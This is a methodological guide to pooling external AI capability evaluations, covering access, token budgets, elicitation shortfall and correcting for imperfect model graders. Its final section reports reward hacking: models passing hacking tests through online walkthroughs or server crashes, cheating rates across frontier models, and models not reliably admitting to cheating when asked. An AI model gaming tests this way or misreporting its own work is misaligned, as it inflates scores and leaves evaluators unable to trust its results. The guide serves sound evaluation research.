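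Besides the access label, the table should show whether the evaluator had the model's raw reasoning or a version without refusal training, because "black-box access" may or may not include either one.

How long evaluators have with a model matters as much as how deep their access is. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build a harness for the model or rerun tests that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI reported giving outside testers a version without safeguards for more than five weeks in the longest case, though it capped the number of queries.

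Limited access mostly leads evaluators to miss abilities, so a low score from a rushed black-box test is weak evidence that a model is safe. A high score from the same test can still be strong evidence of danger if the evaluator had time to check how the model got it. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on existing research and discussions with experts. They didn't measure how many points each level adds to a score, so the access column can help explain a gap between scores but can't be used to calculate a correction.

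### Record what the reports share

Four reports contain less information than they seem to if their authors relied on the same materials. The table needs a note of what each pair has in common. For the four invented hacking evaluations, it might look like this:

| Reports | What they share, besides the task pool |
|---|---|
| Developer and independent group | The developer's advice on prompts and tools |
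| Independent group and first institute | 120 of the same tasks |
| First and second institutes | The harness and the program that grades answers |
| Other three pairs | Nothing known |

Shared tasks are common. The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all included some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Developers also help write tests. OpenAI, for example, built a set of long biorisk questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. STREAM requires a developer to state its role in writing such tests. ISED's conflict-of-interest rule covers financial and working relationships, which a table of shared software would miss.

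Elicitation advice from the developer is harder to judge. It often improves a test, because the developer knows which settings suit the model, but it can also introduce shared bias. The international network recommends that evaluators compare an early run with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a faulty setup, but an evaluator may keep debugging until its scores roughly match the developer's, and the match will look like independent confirmation. The table should record whether the evaluator made this comparison and what the evaluator changed afterwards.

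The same result can also appear twice, when a developer's report quotes a figure that an outside evaluator also publishes in its own report. Matching dates, model versions and task counts usually reveal the duplicate, and the result should get one row that names both reports. A general assurance shouldn't get a row, because it contains no score to pool. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful context when reading METR's result.

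### When results are too unlike to combine

The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether two results belong together. Results 15 points apart may be fair measurements of the same thing, and two identical scores may measure different things. A better rule uses the target and the table:

> Two results can be pooled only if every remaining difference between their rows either involves something the target does not specify or has an effect that somebody has measured well enough to correct for. Otherwise, they should be reported separately.

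If the target allows any harness tuned to the model, results from two evaluators with different tuned harnesses can go into the same pool. If the target specifies "safeguards off", a test with safeguards on doesn't belong in the pool unless someone has run the same tasks both ways and can adjust the score. A blank in a column that the target specifies counts as a difference, so the 52% result with no stated budget belongs in a second, clearly labelled average. It helps to hide the scores from whoever applies the rule, so that nobody excludes a result for being inconvenient.

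Scores from different versions of the same test may not be comparable. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 report used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to select every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on that version.

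Subtracting a fixed amount can't convert scores from one version to the other, because o3 scored 15 points lower on the harder version and o1 scored 24 points lower. The two models tied on the single-choice version, but o3 led by 9 points on the harder one. The single-choice version may have been too easy to show the difference, and OpenAI had also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions. Whatever the cause, these results need separate lines, even though both reports call the test by the same name.

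## Measure how far prompting, tools and budget move a score

Under the pooling rule, an analyst may correct for a difference in setup only if somebody has measured its effect. To measure that effect, an evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks twice, changing only that part of the setup. Published tests of this kind have found effects ranging from nothing to several times the original score.

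### One model, two evaluators

RE-Bench is METR's set of research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches a reference solution that the model receives at the start, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. In early 2025 Anthropic ran four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that the newer model scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21, but that METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The 0.30 difference between the two evaluators' scores for the older model was ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

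AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. That may be right, but Anthropic had also modified the tasks, and it warned in its report that differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable to METR's. The 0.30 gap reflects all these causes, so it can't serve as a correction for any one of them.

AI Lab Watch gives two more examples. Meta's score on one set of hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. The site chose these cases to illustrate bad elicitation, so they show how large the effect can be but may be far from typical.

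A 2026 result isolates the cause better because one evaluator changed only the budget. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task increased one recent frontier model's time horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

### What a larger budget adds

UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million, as OpenAI notes in its advice to evaluators. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

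The effect also appears on shorter hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which the institute and the security firm Irregular each ran some of their private tasks with unusually large token budgets. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run cost only about $10, but reliable estimates need many runs, and the institute cautioned that it had too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

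Results are more mixed in other subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with one simple harness. They ran every task ten times per model, telling the model in half the runs whether each answer it submitted was right. The table shows the average gain from extending the budget beyond what published evaluations typically use.

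| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
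| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already start with budgets of millions of tokens there. UK AISI puts the gain on software tasks at about 25% when the budget starts at 1 million tokens instead. The lack of effect is clearer on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. The institute's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

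A correction measured on one model may not fit the next. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models from the past year, the trend it measured in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps a small budget will therefore underestimate each new generation by more, and last year's correction will probably be too small.

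### Changes that made little difference

Government institutes varied more settings in the third joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and most of the effects they found were small. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a cybersecurity strand and another in which model graders often disagreed with human ones. In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode. The baseline was ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens per run and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

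Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. On Cybench, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs, but it was often repeating itself without making progress, and both models' success rates had levelled off before 1 million tokens. Counting how often a model runs out of tokens is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with a larger budget.

Neither adding reasoning instructions nor removing a single tool had a statistically significant effect in the exercise. The tool test was mild, though, because the institutes removed only the model's direct connection to Bash or Python, two standard ways of running commands and programs, and left both installed. The models often started one from within the other. They might do much worse in a harness without Python installed.

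The null result for prompts also needs care, because the overall analysis combined both models and both benchmarks and could easily miss an effect that appears mainly on one benchmark. On Intercode, Model E scored 67.5% with the baseline prompt and about 62% and 63% with two more elaborate ones. Model F scored 56.5% with the baseline and 55.6% and 50.8% with the others. With ten runs of each of these 79 tasks, the chance error in the difference between two prompts on those tasks is at most 2.5 points, so drops of 5 or 6 points are probably real. The drops also show that adding instructions does not always improve elicitation.

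Temperature was the exception. Seah and colleagues report that higher settings lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the drop for Model F instead. Either way, the same temperature can affect two models differently, and the summary sensibly recommends a quick trial of settings like temperature on each model before the full test.

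The exercise also found faults in the test computers, such as missing files, that affected the baseline. The models ran into these faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Comparing prompts or temperatures couldn't have revealed them, because every setup ran on the same faulty machines.

These null results are hard to generalize to frontier models. The exercise tested only two models, and both solved few of the harder tasks. UK AISI and Irregular say extra budget rarely changed results until about November 2025, because models got stuck early. So while the exercise is good evidence about how those two models respond to such changes, it is weak evidence that the settings don't matter for stronger models.

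### From a measured effect to a correction

A budget curve plots success rate against budget, and an evaluator can draw it from one set of runs at the largest budget. For each smaller budget, the evaluator counts a run as a success only if it succeeded within that budget. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way, and the joint exercise used a similar method. The method works best if the model isn't told its budget, since a model told it must stop at $5 may work differently from one told it can continue.

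In the invented hacking example, the independent group reported 64% with a tuned harness and $100 per task, and the first institute reported 47% with a basic harness and $5. Suppose the independent group's logs give this curve:

| Budget per task | $5 | $10 | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 54% | 58% | 61% | 64% |

At $5, the independent group's score is 3 points above the institute's. The budget therefore accounts for about 14 of the 17 points between them. The other 3 may come from the harness or from chance, since the random error in the difference between two 500-task scores is also about 3 points.

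Two evaluators who both report a budget of 5 million tokens may still have given very different tests, so they should also follow the same rules for spending the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, models averaged 41.7% when McFadyen and colleagues put all the tokens into one long run. When they split the same total into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, the models averaged 60.6%. Success rose by 25 points between the first answer and the last when the model learned whether each answer was right, but by 9 points when it didn't.

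Comparing models at a low budget is safe because the data already exist, but it can understate what the models can do. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges this about its main time-horizon series, which the institute caps at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

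Correcting a score upwards is riskier. Adding the independent group's 14 points to the institute's 47% would give 61%, just above the invented threshold of 60%. But this assumes that an extra $95 would improve the basic harness's score as much as it does the tuned one's. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details. Spending another $90 won't raise the score much if the harness has lost those details after the first $10.

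The institute would do better to extend its own runs. Suppose it picks 100 of its 500 tasks at random, raises the budget for those runs from $5 to $100, and solves 12 more tasks. The measured correction is 12 points, with a chance error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or 3.2 points. The corrected score is 59%, with a chance error of roughly √(2.2² + 3.2²), or 3.9 points, up from 2.2. The result now meets the target's budget condition, but the harness is still untuned, so the score stays on a separate line as a lower bound.

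### Don't extend a rising curve

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the largest budget with the rate at half that budget:

growth = (success at full budget − success at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result is in points per tenfold increase in budget, and they treat anything under 1 point as weak growth. The independent group's curve gives (64 − 61) ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points, so it is clearly still rising. The 64% is a valid estimate for a $100 budget and a lower bound for a larger one.

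Continuing the line would put the model at 74% with $1,000 per task and at 104% with $1 million. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line must flatten somewhere, but the data don't show where. METR researchers expected scores on RE-Bench to flatten as they allowed more attempts, because the models of the time seemed so limited, but the scores kept rising, as joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*. The score from a single long run did tend to flatten, but the best score from many short runs kept improving. An agent could pick out the best run because RE-Bench tasks usually show it a live score. By contrast, the average score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones levelled off below the maximum.

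UK AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but in July 2026 it still listed this as an open question. Until someone has tested such a forecast on similar models and tasks, the report should describe only the budgets tested, for example "64% at $100 per task, still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget."

A model may be capable of more even when a larger token budget doesn't raise its score. The harness may cap the number of steps or lose important information, so that extra tokens don't help. On HealthBench, larger budgets added almost nothing, but letting models submit several answers and counting the best one raised the share of successes by 14 points.

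### Why elicitation error is mostly one-sided

A poor prompt, a missing tool, a small budget or a faulty test computer can hide a model's ability. Fixing them can't make a model solve a problem that is beyond it. These elicitation errors therefore mostly lower scores, whereas sampling noise raises scores about as often as it lowers them.

Economists have a model for errors of this kind. Stochastic frontier analysis, which dates from the 1970s, estimates how far firms fall short of the most they could produce from their labour and equipment. Applied to evaluations, it says:

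y = c − u + e

Here y is the score an evaluator reports. The ceiling, c, is the success rate the model would reach with the best elicitation the target allows, within the target's budget. The elicitation shortfall, u, is zero or more. The noise, e, can be positive or negative and averages zero.

A common choice for u is the half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on zero with the minus signs removed. Small shortfalls are the most common, but if the scale is 10 points, about a third are larger than 10 points. The average shortfall is then 10 × √(2/π), or about 8 points. Averaging scores from many evaluators reduces the noise but not the shortfall. If the ceiling is 66%, the average will settle near 58%, and adding more evaluators of the same kind will only make people more confident in a figure that is about 8 points too low.

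The scale of 10 points is only an illustration. Economists can estimate the scale from the data because one-sided shortfalls give the results a longer tail on the low side. But they often have hundreds of firms, and three or four evaluators are far too few to show the shape of a tail, so the scale has to come from experiments that change the budget or harness, preferably on a similar model.

### Average or maximum

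If shortfalls only lower scores, the highest score should be closest to the ceiling. The table shows how far two summaries of the scores would be from the ceiling on average. It assumes half-normal shortfalls with a scale of 10 points, independent evaluators, and normally distributed noise of equal size in each score.

| Chance error in each score | Average of all scores | Best of 3 | Best of 10 |
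|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 points low | 3.3 points low | 1.2 points low |
| 5 points | 8.0 points low | 1.6 points low | 3.0 points high |
| 10 points | 8.0 points low | 1.8 points high | 9.5 points high |

For a score near 50%, a test of about 100 tasks has a chance error of 5 points, and a test of about 25 tasks has a chance error of 10 points. With large tests and few evaluators, the maximum is clearly a better guide to the ceiling than the average. With small tests and many evaluators, the maximum can overestimate the ceiling by as much as the average underestimates it. The maximum also can't remove a bias that all the evaluators share, such as a weak harness.

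Another objection to taking the maximum score is that it favours any mistake that raises a score. An evaluator may have graded leniently or adjusted its prompts to suit the particular tasks in the test. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Taking the higher figure would have more than doubled the estimate.

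A held-out rerun keeps most of the benefit of the maximum without its luck. It uses the first round of results only to choose a setup, and then tests that setup again:

1. Before looking at any scores, set aside tasks that no evaluator has used for tuning or testing.
2. Choose the setup with the highest score on the other tasks.
3. Fix its prompts, harness, budget and number of attempts.
4. Run it on the new tasks, preferably with a different team in charge, and have people check the successes for reward hacking.
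5. Report the new score, whether or not it is lower than the first.

Suppose three setups all have a true success rate of 60%, and evaluators test each on 100 different tasks. The best of the three scores will average about 64%, purely through luck. A rerun of the winner on new tasks will average 60%, because the luck that got it chosen doesn't carry over. Prompts that suited only the old tasks will lose their advantage too. But a rerun won't correct for a grader that is too lenient, so somebody also has to check the successes.

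McFadyen and colleagues use a simpler guard when they ask which tasks a model can solve at all. They count a task only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each run will succeed at least once in five runs about 23% of the time, but at least twice only about 2% of the time. The rule keeps lucky successes out of a list of tasks that a model can solve reliably, but it would be a bad way to estimate what an attacker who can make many attempts could do.

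In the hacking example, the developer has the highest score, 68%. The independent group could run the developer's harness on 500 new tasks from the pool, which would cost at most $50,000 with the cap of $100 per task. Suppose it gets 65%, with a chance error of 2.1 points. The drop from 68% could be chance, or the developer may have tuned its harness too closely to its own tasks. The new score avoids the bias that comes from picking the highest score, and it is still above the 60% threshold. If the target is the best performance available for $100 per task, 65% is the figure to report, as an estimated lower bound, because someone may still build a better harness.

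## Correct for differences in grading

Two evaluators can give a model the same tasks, tools and budget, see it behave in exactly the same way, and still report different success rates, because they count success differently. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 34 properly and 6 through reward hacking, gets halfway on 20, refuses 10 and fails the other 30. The reported rate then depends on the scoring rule:

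| Scoring rule | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only proper solutions count | 34 / 100 | 34% |
| Hacked solutions count too | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Getting halfway earns half credit, hacking earns none | 44 / 100 | 44% |
| Refusals and hacked runs are left out | 34 / 84 | 40% |
| Hacked solutions count, halfway earns half credit, refusals are left out | 50 / 90 | 56% |

Two of the rules give 40%, so reports with the same score may have used different rules. If the reports publish the counts, the analyst can correct for this without statistics by applying the rule in the written target to every report and recalculating the scores.

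Recounting doesn't help when graders disagree about individual runs. An attack plan that leaves out one step may fail under a strict rubric and pass under a lenient one. Two graders can also apply the same rubric differently. Correcting for that requires measuring how often each grader is wrong.

### How far model graders differ

Language models grade long answers and records of an agent's actions differently. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 68.6%, GPT-5.4-mini 67.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. The order of the proposals also affected decisions. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Grading each run in a separate conversation should prevent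 the order effect, though it costs more because the grader has to read the instructions every time.

The government institutes' third joint exercise compared model graders with human annotators. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models graded how safely AI agents behaved on tasks in nine languages, and the annotators then reviewed the grades. Seah and colleagues found that one model disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the annotators, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies in what the agents did. The annotators could see the models' grades, so they may have disagreed less often than they would have working independently.

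A lenient grader makes the model look less dangerous in a safety test like this one, by marking unsafe behaviour as safe, but more dangerous in a test of hacking ability, by marking failed attacks as successful.

To correct a score, the analyst also needs to know how often each kind of error happens, not just the overall disagreement rate. If the disagreement rate is 23% and every disagreement is a false pass, the grader's pass rate is 23 points too high. If 18 points are false passes and 5 are false fails, it is 13 points too high. If the two kinds are equally common, the pass rate is right even though 23% of the verdicts are wrong.

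Two graders can disagree without either being wrong. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, ran a follow-up on data leaks partly because human and automated graders may judge a task and its context differently. In the rest of this section, "true" therefore means the verdict that careful human graders would reach under the rubric named in the target.

### The correction for an imperfect grader

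Two numbers describe a grader that passes or fails each run. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. Its passes are a mixture of real successes that it recognised and failures that it let through:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

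Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and reports a success rate of 40%. The true rate is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or 28.6%. In 1,000 runs with 286 true successes, this grader would pass 257 of the successes and 143 of the 714 failures, for a total of 400, which matches the reported 40%. A better grader, with 0.95 for both sensitivity and specificity, would pass 272 of the successes and 36 of the failures. It would report about 31% for the same runs, and the 9-point difference would come entirely from grading.

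Subtracting a fixed number of points can't replace the formula, because the error depends on the true rate. If the model never succeeded, the first grader would still report a 20% success rate. At a true rate of 67% its two kinds of error cancel, and at a true rate of 90% it would report only 83%. So this grader scores weak models too high and strong ones too low. The problem is worst for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, this grader will report it in about 21%, and nearly all of those reports will be false alarms.

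### How certain the corrected rate is

Nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly. An evaluator estimates them by having people grade some of the same runs. Suppose a model grades 700 runs, and people also grade 200 of them, picked at random:

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say success | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People say failure | 28 | 112 | 140 |

Sensitivity is 54/60, or 0.90, and specificity is 112/140, or 0.80. On the other 500 runs the model grader reports 40%, so the corrected rate is again 28.6%. Its standard error is:

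√( R(1 − R) / n + (1 − T)² × spec(1 − spec) / m₀ + T² × sens(1 − sens) / m₁ ) ÷ (sens + spec − 1)

R is the reported rate, T is the corrected rate, and n is the number of runs behind R. The human graders found m₀ failures and m₁ successes. The first term comes from random variation in which runs were in the test, and the other two come from not knowing specificity and sensitivity exactly. Here the standard error is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 38%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more accurate when there are few human grades. Treating 0.90 and 0.80 as exact would give a standard error of 3.1 points, which is much too small.

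The people in this example graded 200 random runs and found 60 successes, which alone gives an estimate of 30% with a standard error of only 3.2 points. The evaluator would have done better to ignore the model grader. Lee and colleagues found the same with real graders when they tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. None of the models was accurate enough for its corrected grades to beat using the human votes directly. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their formula implies that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for this correction to beat human grading alone, even with unlimited machine grades.

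### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

The correction above uses the human grades only to learn about the grader. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, also uses them to estimate the success rate itself. In its simplest form, it measures how far the machine grades are off on the runs that people graded, and subtracts that from the machine's rate on the rest:

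estimate = machine rate on the other runs − (machine rate − human rate, on the runs people graded)

In the example, the grading model passed 82 of the 200 human-graded runs, or 41%, while people passed 30% of them, so the model's pass rate was 11 points too high. It passed 40% of the other 500 runs, and subtracting those 11 points gives an estimate of 29%.

A tuned version decides how much attention to pay to the machine:

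estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate on the other runs − machine rate on the runs people graded)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple form, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine grades. Here, a λ of about 0.43 minimises the chance error. The machine's figure is 41% for the human-graded runs and 40% for the rest, which suggests that the human-graded runs were slightly easier. The method therefore lowers the human figure from 30% to 29.6%.

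| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades, uncorrected | 40% | 2.2 points, plus a bias of about 11 points |
| Human grades only | 30% | 3.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 28.6% | 4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 29% | 3.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 29.6% | 2.7 points |

Only the tuned version has a smaller chance error than the human grades alone. To reduce that error from 3.2 points to 2.7 without the machine, people would have to grade about 290 runs instead of 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the simple version has a smaller chance error than the sensitivity and specificity correction, and that for pass-or-fail grades no method that makes equally few assumptions can improve on the tuned version.

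The method needs enough human grades to work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that reports such statistics only if humans have graded at least 15 items. The package has this minimum because earlier work found that, with very few human grades, the method can do worse than those grades alone. Fifteen is a bare minimum, since 15 human grades have a standard error of about 12 percentage points at a success rate of 30%.

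The human-graded runs also have to be a random sample. Evaluators often want to send people the strange or suspicious runs, which helps find problems but biases estimates of how common they are. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this kind of selection on a collection of conversations that users had rated. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimates stayed too low as the sample grew, while the error bars shrank around the wrong answer. Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because it uses the same biased sample to estimate the machine's errors.

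Someone combining other people's reports will often have to use the older correction, the sensitivity and specificity formula, because prediction-powered inference needs human grades of runs from the test in question. The formula needs only the published score and the grader's error rates, which may come from another test. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that the formula stays unbiased when the model's success rate differs between the runs used to check the grader and the runs being scored, while prediction-powered inference does not. But the formula works only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets of runs.

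### Borrowing information from similar graders

An evaluator may use a dozen rubrics and have only a few human grades for each. Hierarchical calibration uses partial pooling, which estimates all the graders' errors together and pulls each estimate towards the group average, more strongly where there are fewer human grades.

Suppose people have checked one grader on only 20 failed runs and found a specificity of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.10. Graders with similar rubrics have an average specificity of 0.84, and their true values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight on the grader's own result is:

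0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2

The pooled specificity is therefore 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.84, or about 0.81. If the grader reports 40% and has a sensitivity of 0.90, the estimated true rate is 17% using its own specificity and 30% using the pooled one. Pooling greatly improves the estimate if the 0.70 was low by chance, but it leaves most of the error uncorrected if this grader really is more lenient than the others. Only more human grades can show which is true.

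The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but doesn't test exactly this use. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a hierarchical method for graders that score from 1 to 5, which fits a straight line for each rubric, human score = α + β × machine score. The machine scores were off by 0.71 points on average, and 100 examples with known scores were enough to bring the average to within 0.08 points of the reference. With 1,500 examples, a more flexible neural network did better on individual answers, because a straight line can't fit a curved relationship however much data it has. Morandi simulated the biased grader, used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones, and tested a single rubric, so the experiment supports the straight-line correction but provides little evidence about pooling across rubrics.

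Kawano and colleagues tested pooling across categories of task. They made a tuned prediction-powered estimate for each category, then moved each one towards the value predicted from the other categories. On both a benchmark and a set of human-graded conversations, the pooled estimates were more accurate than the separate ones, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. It is reasonable to expect comparable gains from pooling graders, as long as the graders are similar to one another.

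### When a grader is too poor to correct

The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes. Because the formula divides by J, a poor grader magnifies every other error. A 2-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 3 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and 20 points when J is 0.1.

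*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. In the study, models graded two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate reference grades for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

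An evaluator who borrows a grader's error rates from another model should therefore have people grade at least a sample of the new model's runs. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and the difference between models, but gives no cut-off above which a correction is safe. For graders that give scores, Morandi suggests rewriting the grader's instructions if β is probably below about 0.3, because no correction will work.

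For pass-or-fail grades, if the corrected estimate has a larger standard error than an estimate from the human grades alone, it is better to use the human grades. An impossible corrected rate is also a warning sign. A grader with a specificity of 0.80 should pass about 20% of runs even if the model never succeeds, so if it passes only 12%, the formula gives a true rate of −11%. In a large test, a result like this means the error rates used in the correction don't apply to these runs.

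Often the analyst won't have any error rates. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. This correction matters because a grader that fails every run will agree with people 90% of the time if 90% of runs are failures. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share may not hold for the whole field. When a report gives no error rates, the analyst can ask for the transcripts and grade a random sample. If that isn't possible, the analyst should leave the report's results uncorrected and list them on a separate line, unless plausible error rates would leave the conclusion unchanged.

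### Reward hacking is a grading decision

A program that checks for the right answer can correctly pass a model that didn't use the ability being tested. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found models that had passed hacking tests by looking up walkthroughs online, or by crashing a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a specific weakness. The evaluator has to decide how to score these false passes.

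The decision about how to count cheating can matter more than everything else in the report. Excluding hacked successes more than halved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4. The decision mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR (2026) published three estimates for Sol from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

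Leaving out the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on similar runs where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have solved somewhere between none and all of the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as failure therefore gives a lower bound on its success rate, and counting it as success gives an upper bound. If 50 of 100 runs are honest successes and 12 are hacked, the bounds are 50% and 62%. If both bounds are on the same side of a threshold, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the evaluator should close the loophole and run those tasks again.

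Evaluators also differ in how hard they look for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes using language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. UK AISI used a language model to monitor its hacking tests, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models studied tried to cheat. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These are rates of attempted cheating, so the institute's published scores aren't necessarily inflated by the same amount. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing, and as far as they know, no reported success came from cheating.

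Asking a model about cheating is a poor substitute for reading its transcripts. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who relied on their answers would disqualify too few runs and report higher scores than one who read the transcripts.

UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating, but false alarms can push a reported rate above the true one, especially when cheating is rare. GPT-5.4's reported rate is 14.1%. If the monitor catches 80% of cheating and flags no honest runs, the true rate is 0.141 ÷ 0.80, or 17.6%. If it also flags 5% of honest runs, the formula gives (0.141 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or 12.1%. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

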